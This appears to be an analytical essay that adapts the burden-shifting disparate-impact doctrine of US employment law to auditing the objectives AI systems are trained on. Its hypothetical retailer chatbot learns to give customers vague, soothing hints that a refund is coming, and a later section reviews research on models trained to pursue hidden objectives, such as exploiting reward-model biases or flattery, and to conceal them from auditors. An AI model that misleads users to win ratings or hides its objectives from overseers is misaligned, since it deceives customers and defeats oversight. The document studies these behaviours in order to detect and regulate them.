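# Burden-shifting justification standards as a template for auditing AI objectives

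## The three-step rule from employment law and what an AI objective is

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States employment law. It covers hiring and promotion rules that apply equally to everyone but exclude one racial, religious or other protected group far more than others, whatever the employer intended. Lawyers call it burden-shifting because the duty to prove something moves from one side to the other during the case. Workers must first show that a rule has this effect. The employer must then prove that the rule is related to the job.

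Developers train or set most AI systems to maximise an objective, such as a score, a predicted quantity or a ranking goal. The objective is seldom what anybody ultimately wants. For example, a video company may want satisfied viewers but set its recommendation system to maximise minutes watched. If people can show that such an objective causes harm, should the deployer (the party that puts the system into use) have to prove that the objective is sound, or should the people harmed have to prove that it is unsound? Employment law has had an answer to a similar question about tests and diplomas since 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

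### Griggs v. Duke Power

The Duke Power Company employed 95 people, 14 of them Black, at its generating station on the Dan River in Draper, North Carolina. Until 1965, it openly restricted Black workers to the Labor department, which did the cleaning and odd jobs. The top wage there was $1.565 an hour, less than the lowest wage elsewhere in the plant, $1.705, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (Boreman, 1970).

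In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for an initial job in any department except Labor, and for a transfer from Coal Handling to the better "inside" departments. When it gave up open segregation in 1965, it extended the diploma requirement to transfers out of Labor. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965. That day the company began requiring new employees who wanted jobs outside Labor to earn satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to having the diploma. In September it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for a transfer by passing two tests, the twelve-minute Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the half-hour Bennett test of mechanical comprehension.

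Thirteen of the fourteen Black workers sued in October 1966. According to *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014), they put Willie Griggs's name first because he was the youngest and presumably the least worried about being fired.

The Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, includes a footnote with two pairs of figures on how badly the requirements hurt Black workers. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had completed high school, against 12% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that administers Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. Neither pair describes Duke Power's own applicants. This was thin evidence by later standards, but that mattered little because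 the appeals judges on both sides had already agreed that white workers did far better on the requirements.

The dispute was over whether the requirements were justified. Duke Power admitted, as Boreman noted, that it had not formally studied how they related to anyone's ability to do the work. It argued that its business was growing more complex and that some employees could not read or reason well enough to move up. It also trained its own supervisors, so it wanted recruits who could be promoted. These reasons were plausible, and the majority of the appeals court accepted them. The majority was looking for bad intent and found none, because the diploma rule dated from 1955, years before any law gave the company a reason to disguise what it was doing.

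Sobeloff dissented on this point in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*, and his opinion makes an observation that is especially useful for thinking about AI. The company's expert, a psychologist, had testified that the tests were valid for telling whether a person had the intelligence and mechanical ability characteristic of a high school graduate. The company had therefore checked the tests against the diploma without anyone checking whether the job required what the diploma represented. A study to compare the tests with actual work at Dan River began in 1966 and was still unfinished when the expert testified.

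On March 8, 1971, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that under Title VII the employer has to prove that a requirement bears "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". The Court acknowledged some good intentions, such as the company's paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, but held that they did not excuse the requirement. The available evidence suggested that the work did not require a diploma. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work without one, and between July 1965 and November 1966 the share of non-graduates among white employees who were promoted was almost the same as their share of the white workforce.

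Duke Power also relied on a provision of Title VII that expressly permits any "professionally developed ability test" that an employer does not design, intend or use to discriminate. The Wonderlic and the Bennett were professionally developed, but the Court adopted the EEOC's reading, under which such a test must still be job-related. Sobeloff had already explained why, noting that a professionally developed typing test would not be a suitable way to choose teachers. Employers could still use tests and did not have to prefer less qualified applicants. The Court left open whether a company could test for jobs that recruits would reach only later if it showed a genuine need, which Duke Power had not done.

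### The three steps

*Griggs* itself contains two of the three steps. Congress wrote all of them into the statute in 1991, and in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* they run, in substance, as follows:

1. The complaining party shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
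3. Even if the employer succeeds, the complaining party can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

On the usual reading, the alternative must do less harm and cost the employer little. How much the second step requires has long been disputed. In June 2026 the Justice Department took the lenient side, declaring that a practice need only be reasonable, useful or helpful to a valid business purpose. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or remove private and state-law claims.

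Much of the rule's force comes from making the employer lose when nobody knows whether a test is useful. Duke Power, not the workers at Dan River, had to prove that the Wonderlic was useful for picking boiler operators, and it lost because it had no study. A lack of evidence still decides cases. In the opinion piece *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, describes a trucking company that turned women away as drivers because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had done such work before. Burrows reports that the EEOC obtained relief for them in 2021.

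### Objective, reward function, reward model, learned objective

Applying the rule to AI requires specifying what replaces the test. There are several candidates, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ.

Suppose a furniture retailer puts a chatbot on its support page. The retailer's intended outcome is that customers get their problems solved. It cannot easily observe that outcome at the end of a chat, but it can observe the one-to-five-star ratings that some customers leave. So it has the chatbot trained to earn high ratings, which become the **objective**.

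The **reward function** scores the chatbot's behaviour during training. It takes a customer's message *x* and the chatbot's reply *y* and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*). In the simplest case, this is the number of stars the customer gave. The training procedure generates many replies, scores each one, and adjusts the chatbot so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over many rounds, the average *r* goes up.

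Few customers leave ratings, however, and no customer has seen most of the trial replies generated during training. Developers commonly address this by training a second model, the **reward model**, on the conversations that do have ratings, so that it can predict the rating a new reply would receive. These predictions serve as the reward in place of customers' ratings, but they introduce new errors. For example, if longer replies got better ratings in the data, the reward model may predict higher ratings for replies just because they are long.

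A customer might ask for a refund that the retailer's policy rules out. A reply that says so plainly might get a predicted rating of 2.1 stars, while a warm, vague reply hinting that the money is on its way might get 4.6, so training favours the second. After enough cases like this, the chatbot may have learned to solve problems where it can and soothe people where it cannot, or it may have learned only to please them. The system's **learned objective** is whatever it actually pursues after training. Nobody wrote this objective down, and it can differ from the reward function even when the reward function contains no mistake, because quite different dispositions can earn the same scores in training and produce different behaviour only later, with customers and complaints that training did not cover.

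An AI objective can be a prediction target rather than a reward. A hiring tool that sorts applicants usually predicts some quantity, which its builder has to choose. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gives sales revenue, annual review scores and "grit" as examples. A tool that predicts review scores may rank the same applicants differently from one that predicts sales, so choosing between them is a choice of objective, though it may look like a technical detail.

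With these terms the analogy can go into a table. It is an analogy only; no statute draws it.

| In employment law | At Duke Power | For an AI system | In the chatbot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or other requirement | Diploma rule, Wonderlic and Bennett tests | Objective | High customer ratings |
| Job performance | Good work in the inside departments | Intended outcome | Customers' problems solved |
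| Excluded applicants | Black workers in the Labor department | Harmed people | Customers misled about refunds |
| Employer | Duke Power | Deployer | The retailer |

The second row matters most. If the retailer answered complaints with a careful study showing that its reward model predicts star ratings very accurately, it would repeat the mistake of Duke Power's expert, who showed that the tests could stand in for a diploma. The complaint is about the link between ratings and solved problems, which the study does not address. It would not help much to reply that the reward model came from a reputable supplier. That is the "professionally developed" defence again, and it still leaves open what the model was developed for.

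### Where the pairing is weakest

Training repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score, whereas a hiring test does not change applicants in this way. People do prepare for tests, and a worker at Dan River could study for a diploma at the company's expense, but the Wonderlic did not itself alter applicants until they scored higher. An employer who finds that high scorers do better work can therefore reasonably expect the next applicants to resemble the last. If a deployer finds that highly rated replies tend to be helpful, that finding describes replies written before the chatbot was trained on ratings. Training may then weaken the connection between ratings and helpfulness, so the deployer's evidence of validity may no longer hold.

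The other weak point is that many AI harms do not fall more heavily on one group than another. Title VII protects people against disadvantage by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and its first step compares groups, as with the figures of 34% against 12% and 58% against 6%. Some AI harms would show up in such a comparison, but the chatbot's false hints about refunds may mislead customers of every group at the same rate. An auditor would then have to compare how customers fared with how they would have fared under another chatbot, or none, which is harder to establish than a difference in pass rates.

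The Court in *Griggs* traced the gap in test results to inferior, segregated schooling, and read Title VII as a law against practices that "freeze" the effects of past discrimination in place. That gave it a particular reason to make the employer justify its requirements. Anyone who wants deployers to justify objectives that harm everyone alike needs a different reason. The most likely one is that the deployer adopted the objective and is better placed than its customers to find out whether it works. I think that is a decent reason, but it lacks the statutory backing that the workers at Dan River had.

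### How far the rule has reached

Plaintiffs and regulators have applied the rule to algorithms that screen job applicants and, under separate statutes, to algorithms that assess borrowers. Burrows argues that under Title VII the question for any screening device, including a machine-scored résumé, is whether it measures what the job requires. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that the software company Workday must face claims that its product unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. Workday supplied the tool and other firms used it, whereas Duke Power bought its tests and applied them itself, so its case did not present the Court with this division of roles.

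The rule has also shaped what vendors talk about. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job candidates. Fifteen mentioned bias, adverse impact or legal compliance. Only five mentioned validation, and two of those said only that they had done it. Vendors may do more validation than they publish, but the pattern makes sense under a three-step rule, because a vendor whose tool shows no large gap between groups never reaches the second step, where it would have to defend what the tool predicts.

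No court or statute appears to have applied the rule to a reward function as such. The closest the rule has come to an AI objective is a hiring tool's prediction target.

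## Showing harm and tracing it to an objective

The first of the three steps requires a large enough gap and a particular practice that causes it. Lawyers have a rough numerical rule for the size of the gap. The cause is harder to establish, especially when the practice is one part of a trained model.

### How large a gap counts

The rule of thumb comes from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted jointly to tell employers how to check their tests. An employer calculates each group's selection rate, the share of that group's applicants who are selected. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact.

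Suppose an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.42/0.60 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. A smaller employer hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women, and its ratio of 0.67 is slightly worse. But if it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rates would have been equal, so its ratio is weak evidence.

A significance test estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap if the employer's procedure treated both groups alike. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, a common version is

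*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The denominator is the typical size of a chance gap, so *z* expresses the actual gap as a multiple of it. For the larger employer, *p* is 102/200 = 0.51, the denominator is about 0.071 and *z* is 0.18/0.071, or about 2.5. Chance would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, only about 1% of the time. For the smaller employer *z* is about 0.9, and chance would do it more than a third of the time. (The formula is crude for groups of ten. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes one by one, gives about two-thirds.) By convention, a *z* above roughly 2 is significant.

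| Hired, men | Hired, women | Ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The last row shows the opposite mismatch. With enough applicants, a gap of three percentage points is almost certainly real, although it easily passes the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a gap that fails the rule may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a gap that passes may still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". When an employer's numbers are too small, the agencies may consider evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. Using evidence from elsewhere would suit AI systems well, since many deployers use the same model.

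Much of this was lost when programmers turned the rule into software. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, examined seven toolkits for checking AI systems for bias and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI's documentation called a ratio above 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Aequitas extended the threshold to quantities the guidelines never applied it to, such as false-positive rates. According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.80 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and judges give more weight to significance tests. Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, still define disparate impact as a ratio of positive outcomes, though they call the four-fifths rule only an initial screen and criticise the ratio for ignoring context.

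Watkins and colleagues also point out that the ratio changes if one counts refusals instead of selections. This is a serious defect for measuring AI harms, because most of them are rare. If a chatbot misleads 2% of one group and 4% of another, it misleads the second group twice as often. But it serves 98% of the first group and 96% of the second properly, and the ratio of those figures is 0.98, which passes easily.

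The guidelines may not remain in place much longer. After the Justice Department called them unconstitutional in a June 2026 opinion, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC plans to propose rescinding them. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) describes this plan as a statement of intent that does not change existing law. Rescission would remove the agencies' rule of thumb but not the statutory duty to show a disparate impact.

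### Which practice caused it

The best-known statement of the requirement to name a cause is in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 U.S. Supreme Court case about salmon canneries in Alaska. Nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other jobs, and the workers who sued relied on that contrast. The Court held that this was the wrong comparison, because the other jobs included accountants, boat captains and engineers, and cannery workers were not the pool of people qualified for them. At one cannery, 52% of the cannery workers were nonwhite, but only 15% to 17% of new hires for office and medical jobs were. Those hiring figures would prove little if 15% to 17% of the qualified applicants were also nonwhite.

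The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people, the reason may be that lonely people use chatbots more. Comparing the two groups would not show what effect the chatbot has, just as the cannery figures did not show how the companies chose their accountants.

Even a sound comparison would not have been enough. The workers blamed nepotism, separate hiring channels, preferences for rehiring and subjective judgement, but offered one set of statistics for all of them. The Court required proof that each practice had a significantly disparate impact, since employers would otherwise have to answer for "the myriad of innocent causes" that can unbalance a workforce. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, gives a more practical reason: an employer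 cannot justify a practice without knowing which one the complaint is about. Similarly, a retailer told only that its chatbot harms customers does not know whether to defend the training reward, the underlying model or its own instructions.

The Court foresaw the complaint that this asks too much of workers. It replied that they could obtain the employer's records through discovery, the pre-trial exchange of evidence, and that the guidelines required employers to keep such records. But the Court weakened this reply in a footnote, where it noted that the record-keeping rules exempted certain seasonal jobs and so might not fully bind the canneries. A year earlier, in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust*, a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court had conceded that workers may have difficulty identifying the specific practice when an employer relies on subjective judgement.

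In 1991 Congress overrode another part of *Wards Cove*, on the burden of persuasion, but kept the duty to identify a practice and added an exception to it. If the complaining party demonstrates that the elements of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An employer who shows that a specific practice does not cause the disparity does not have to justify that practice.

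Applying this to the furniture retailer's chatbot means listing its elements. The developer first pretrained the model, which means training it to predict a very large body of text, some of it presumably written by evasive salespeople. Next came training on a weighted sum of rewards, such as

*r* = *w*₁ × (predicted stars) + *w*₂ × (chat ends without a human agent) + *w*₃ × (accuracy about store policy).

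Finally, the retailer wrote a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) that included a line about keeping customers positive.

These elements can be removed separately, by deleting the line from the prompt or setting *w*₁ to zero, but their effects may not be separable. Suppose the chatbot misleads customers in 6% of refund conversations. The figure is 3% without the star reward, 3% without the line in the prompt, and 2% without either. Together, the two elements add four points to the 2% that would have occurred anyway. Each adds one point by itself, and the other two points arise only when both are present. Removing either element therefore seems to prevent three points of harm, and adding those two reductions would overstate the total as six.

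A complainant with these figures would not need the exception. Dropping the star reward would halve the harm, which is a good reason to call it a cause, even if the prompt is another. The exception would be more plausible for pretraining, where nobody can assign a share of the harm to each of millions of documents. An outsider who cannot run the tests might also want to use it, but the wording doesn't help them, because Congress wrote about elements that are not *capable* of separation, and the developer may well be able to separate them.

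Success under the exception could also leave the star reward unexamined. The retailer would then have to justify the chatbot as a whole, and it might do so by showing that the chatbot answers most questions well.

### Experiments that could single out a reward

Retraining the model without the suspect reward is the most direct test. The developer goes back to the pretrained model, sets *w*₁ to zero, repeats the later training and puts the same refund questions to both versions. Two runs with identical rewards can by chance produce somewhat different models, so the developer should train each version several times and check that the difference between versions exceeds the difference between runs of the same version. Even then, removing one term gives the others more relative weight. If the new model ends more chats without a human agent, that may account for some of the change in harm.

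This procedure avoids a second round of pretraining, but every repeat takes computing time and skilled work. Only a party with the pretrained model, the reward models and the training data can run it. That is usually the developer, so a retailer that rents its chatbot would have to ask the developer to run the test. Outside researchers can try the experiment on a model with public weights, but their results would be about that model rather than the retailer's chatbot. The prompt is much easier to test, because the retailer can delete a line and rerun old conversations at little expense.

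It is easier to compare successive versions of a product. If misleading replies doubled after an update, the update is a plausible cause, and anyone who saved enough conversations from before and after can count them. But developers tend to change several things in one release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. A before-and-after comparison can therefore link the harm to the release without showing that the reward caused it. Customers' questions may also have changed in the meantime. For instance, more customers ask about refunds in January.

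Randomised deployment removes that last problem. The retailer randomly assigns each incoming customer to one of the two versions, so the two groups differ only by chance. It needs about 750 refund conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 6% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. If the harm were a hundred times rarer, it would need about 78,000 per version. Some harms also develop slowly, so a trial of whether people become dependent on a chatbot might have to follow them for months.

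Trials of this kind raise an ethical worry about exposing people to a suspect system. The worry applies fully to a version nobody has used yet, but it is weaker when the suspect version already serves everyone, because the trial then moves some customers away from it.

Randomly assigning customers to different versions shows only which version does more harm. To attribute the harm to the reward, an auditor needs versions that differ in the reward. The best evidence therefore comes from retraining the model without the star reward and then randomly assigning customers to the original or the retrained version. The developer has to do the retraining, and the deployer, who controls access to the customers, has to do the random assignment. A complainant can't do either step without their cooperation.

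### Harms that fall on everyone

If a chatbot makes people dependent on it, deceives them or gives them unsafe advice at the same rate in every group, the ratio of harm rates between groups is 1, so showing harm requires another baseline.

One possibility is to compare a system's output with the right answer. Briscoe and Gebremedhin propose an index of bias that compares what each group received with what it should have received. For a group of *n* people, they subtract the number who wrongly missed a benefit from the number who wrongly got it and divide by *n*; the index is the difference between two groups' results. Each group's result can be calculated without a second group. Pharmacists could grade a chatbot's advice on doses, and the retailer could check its chatbot's claims against the refund policy. But undeserved benefits cancel undeserved losses in this formula, so a chatbot that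 wrongly promised five refunds and wrongly denied five would score zero. It would be better to count the harmful errors directly.

This baseline does not work for dependence, because no single reply constitutes dependence and nobody knows the correct number of hours to spend with a chatbot. Even for refunds, we cannot tell from a count of errors how many were avoidable. To find out, we have to compare the system with another one, and there are two obvious candidates.

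The previous version is a convenient baseline, because the deployer usually has the data and it is natural to object when an update makes things worse, but it works badly as a legal trigger. A first release has no predecessor to compare it with. A developer whose first release was harmful faces an easier standard for later releases than one who was careful from the start. Harm can also accumulate. If each release may be 5% worse than the last, ten updates can leave users with 63% more harm without any single update attracting attention. Comparing every release with the same reference version would prevent this accumulation but not solve the other problems.

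Another option is to compare the system with something else the deployer could feasibly have used, such as the same model without the star reward, a competitor's product or a staffed helpline. Suppose the old chatbot misled 40 customers per thousand refund conversations, the new one misleads 42, and a version without the star reward would mislead 15. The new chatbot is only slightly worse than the old one, but it misleads nearly three times as many customers as the version without the star reward would. The previous version can also be the stricter baseline. If the old chatbot misled only 10 per thousand because it passed every hard question to a human, and both the new one and the best automated alternative mislead 15, then comparison with the old chatbot triggers an inquiry but comparison with the alternative does not.

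I think the feasible alternative is the better baseline, because it helps show whether the harm was avoidable. It overlaps with the third step of the legal rule, where the complaining party offers a practice that serves the employer's purpose about as well. If complainants had to prove equal usefulness at the outset, they would have to win the third step before the deployer had justified anything. The first step should therefore require only an alternative that does the same basic job, and leave the comparison of usefulness for later. Without that minimum, complainants could cite a chatbot that never misleads anyone because it declines every question. A comparison with the previous version is easy to make and could still help an auditor decide where to look.

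Whichever baseline an auditor uses, the threshold for rare harms should be a number of additional people harmed, because a ratio can make a rare harm look negligible, as it did with 98% against 96%. If 42 of 1,000 conversations cause harm with one version and 15 of 1,000 with the other, the excess is 27 per thousand, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12 to 42. A rule could require an excess of at least 10 per thousand, although that figure is arbitrary, as four-fifths is. The whole interval would then lie above the threshold, and the deployer would have to answer.

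### Does everything end up on trial?

Critics of disparate impact object that it covers nearly everything. The Office of Legal Counsel asserts that almost every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some protected group. Its opinion is the executive branch's reading of the law and does not bind courts, but the objection is fair, and it is stronger for AI. Employment law specifies which groups and what kind of decision to examine, but an auditor of a chatbot could measure dependence, flattery, wasted time, bad advice and much else. With twenty independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless system would have a 64% chance of failing at least one.

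A low threshold for requiring justification also changes what deployers do. In *Wards Cove* the Court feared that employers would adopt racial quotas to avoid the expense of defending their methods. Watkins and colleagues describe a milder software counterpart, a technique that adjusts the data until the ratio passes. A retailer that feared an audit might stop its chatbot from discussing refunds, which would reduce the count of misleading replies to zero without helping anyone.

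The causation requirement and a minimum effect size address much of this. The complainant would have to name the harm and the suspect reward before the test, then show that removing the reward reduces the harm by more than an amount fixed in advance. A second experiment aimed at one of the twenty measures would rule out most false alarms, and the minimum would exclude trivial harms. Employment law already contains both filters, since complainants must identify a practice and the guidelines refer to practical significance.

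Significance tests do not settle how large the minimum harm should be. A limit of ten misled customers per thousand may be too strict for a furniture shop, but a limit of ten lethal doses per thousand would be far too lax. A chatbot that causes one death in a million conversations would fall below almost any threshold based only on frequency. The rule would therefore have to weigh severity too, and significance tests don't show how much weight to give it.

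The causation requirement also makes challengers produce the most expensive evidence, although they are the side least able to do so. Workers at a cannery could compare pass rates once they had the employer's records. Customers who can prove that a chatbot misleads them cannot retrain it to test whether its objective is the cause, and they may not even know that the objective was star ratings.

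## Finding out what a system is optimised for

A customer whom the furniture retailer's chatbot misled about a refund has seen only one conversation, so she cannot tell how many other customers got the same answer or why the chatbot gave it. Job applicants are in a similar position. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) describes the plaintiff in the Workday case, who applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform and was rejected every time. One rejection came in less than an hour and many came outside business hours, so he could guess that a machine was making the decisions, but he could not tell from the timing what it was predicting.

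### Missing information or weak law

Kim and Eisler, both law professors, argue that the obstacle for such plaintiffs is "not legal but informational". They reject the widespread view among legal scholars that algorithms are too opaque for existing discrimination law, on the grounds that disparate-impact law never required anyone to look inside the decision-maker. An investigator can run an algorithm on a set of applications, compare the results by group, change one detail and run it again, which nobody can do with a hiring manager. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a class action against Wal-Mart because the plaintiffs could not show that thousands of managers used their discretion in a common way. By contrast, a federal court described Workday's system as a "unified policy". Opacity can even hurt the defendant, who must justify a model that its own engineers cannot explain.

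According to this account, few plaintiffs have won such cases because applicants often do not know that an algorithm handled their application, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose three remedies. Testers would submit invented applications, as they have long done to detect housing discrimination. Employers, lenders and landlords would have to report outcomes by group. Regulators could demand aggregate results, but not source code.

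These remedies would do much to show harm, but they would not reveal the objective. A regulator with complete figures for the retailer's chatbot could see that it misleads 42 customers per thousand and still not know whether the cause is the star reward, the prompt or the pretraining. Anyone who wants the deployer to justify its objective needs to know the cause, but Kim and Eisler do not, because they confine their argument to disparities between protected groups and treat the whole algorithm as the practice being challenged.

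An earlier proposal, *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), goes further in this direction. It distinguishes the "screener", the program that scores applicants, from the "trainer", the program that uses data to build the screener. Reading the screener's code reveals little about what it will do, so one has to run it. But people chose what the trainer was to optimise and which data it used, and a court can examine those choices. Kleinberg and colleagues would therefore require developers to store all the components, including the training data, and open them to examination and experiment. A court could then look up the outcome that the tool predicts, such as revenue, and consider whether it was a reasonable choice, instead of trying to infer why a manager hired a particular salesperson.

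Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about tools that predict an outcome for each candidate, and noted that other kinds of algorithm would need separate analysis. The recorded objective of a tool that ranks applicants by predicted sales is a fair description of what the tool does, but a chatbot's reward function is a less reliable guide to how the chatbot behaves.

### Stated objective, computed reward, learned objective

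The stated objective is the aim of training given in the developer's documents. For the retailer's chatbot, it might appear in a design memo as the formula from the previous section, with weights of 0.4 on predicted stars, 0.2 on ending the chat without a human agent, and 0.4 on accuracy about store policy. An auditor can get the memo by asking for it if the developer is required to answer.

The computed reward is the number the training code produced, and an ordinary bug can make it differ from the reward described in the memo. In the refund example, the plain refusal has 2.1 predicted stars and the warm, vague reply has 4.6. If the code rescales stars to run from 0 to 1, these ratings become 0.275 and 0.9. If neither reply brings in a human agent, the middle term is the same for both and can be left out. The refusal is accurate and scores 0.4 × 0.275 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.51. The vague reply is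 misleading, so it should get nothing for accuracy and score 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Training under the memo therefore favours the refusal.

Suppose the accuracy checker gives full marks to any reply in which it finds no definite claim to check. The vague reply makes no definite claim, so it scores 0.76 and training favours it. Nobody could discover this from the memo, but an auditor could do so in minutes by feeding both replies to the reward code. This is possible only if the developer has kept the code and the versions of the reward models it used in training.

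Nobody wrote down the learned objective, so a developer may hand over everything it has and still not disclose it. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour in situations that training did not cover, or from its internal workings. Training data can suggest what to look for.

### Audits of models with a hidden objective

Researchers have measured how well auditors can find a learned objective by building models whose objective they already know. In the best-known experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a version of Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all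 reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

The remaining preferences, which training never rewarded, test what the model has learned. If it acts on them too, it has probably learned to seek high scores from reward models in general, and not just 47 separate habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with somewhat different training, and found this pattern.

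Marks and colleagues gave the original model to four teams of human auditors who did not know its objective, and three of the teams found it. One technique, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, revealed something about the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples. Another, having it continue a third-person description of "the assistant", did so in 11.4%. Tools for reading the model's internals also helped, mostly by leading auditors to training documents that gave evidence of the objective.

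Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the exercise. Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator that it could run many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigation found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Success depended mainly on searching the training data and reading the model's internals.

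A complainant will rarely have the training data, so the newest follow-up on this model, from May 2026, is the most relevant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of the model to describe its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in ordinary English. They trained a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without any training data, AI auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so an auditor has to confirm what they suggest by other means.

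Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that access to more data can make an auditor perform worse. AI auditors that could search only the first-stage documents did better than those that could search the data from every stage. The second group tended to assume that the problem lay in the later training and spent most of their searches there. A developer that must open its records to auditors should therefore also have to index them.

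Auditors can sometimes do better without reading a model's internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the internals. It generated many pieces of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. That still takes more access than a customer has, since the retailer's support page only allows chat. On the models whose training made them hardest to audit, success averaged 22.2% across tools.

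Comparing a model with an earlier version may also help. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes methods that compare a model with a reference version to bring out words that later training suppressed. One method greatly improved on previous results for the AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but hardly helped with those that had learned it from sample conversations.

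None of these figures transfers directly to a commercial chatbot. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that help find implanted behaviours may help less with behaviours that arise naturally. Implanted behaviours may be easier to find because narrow training leaves traces that are fairly easy to read.

Even so, on these figures a clean audit proves little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chatbot has a harmful hidden objective, and that an audit detects such an objective 15% of the time and never gives a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still 0.2 × 0.85 / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8), or about 17.5%. With a detection rate of 58%, it would fall to about 9.5%. A deployer should therefore not be able to justify its system merely by reporting that an audit found no hidden objective. A positive finding confirmed by behavioural tests is much stronger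 evidence.

### What developers already have to disclose

The closest existing duty to disclose an objective is in the EU AI Act. Its *Annex XI* (2024) lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must prepare, including the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The level of detail may vary with the model's size and risk profile. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must give the documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Businesses that build on the model receive separate information under Annex XII.

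Annex IV sets a similar requirement for high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment and credit assessment among the stand-alone uses. The original date for these stand-alone uses was 2 August 2026.

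Recent US state laws on large AI developers mainly cover safety policies and incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 imposes similar duties but allows 15 days to report an incident, and it also protects whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers.

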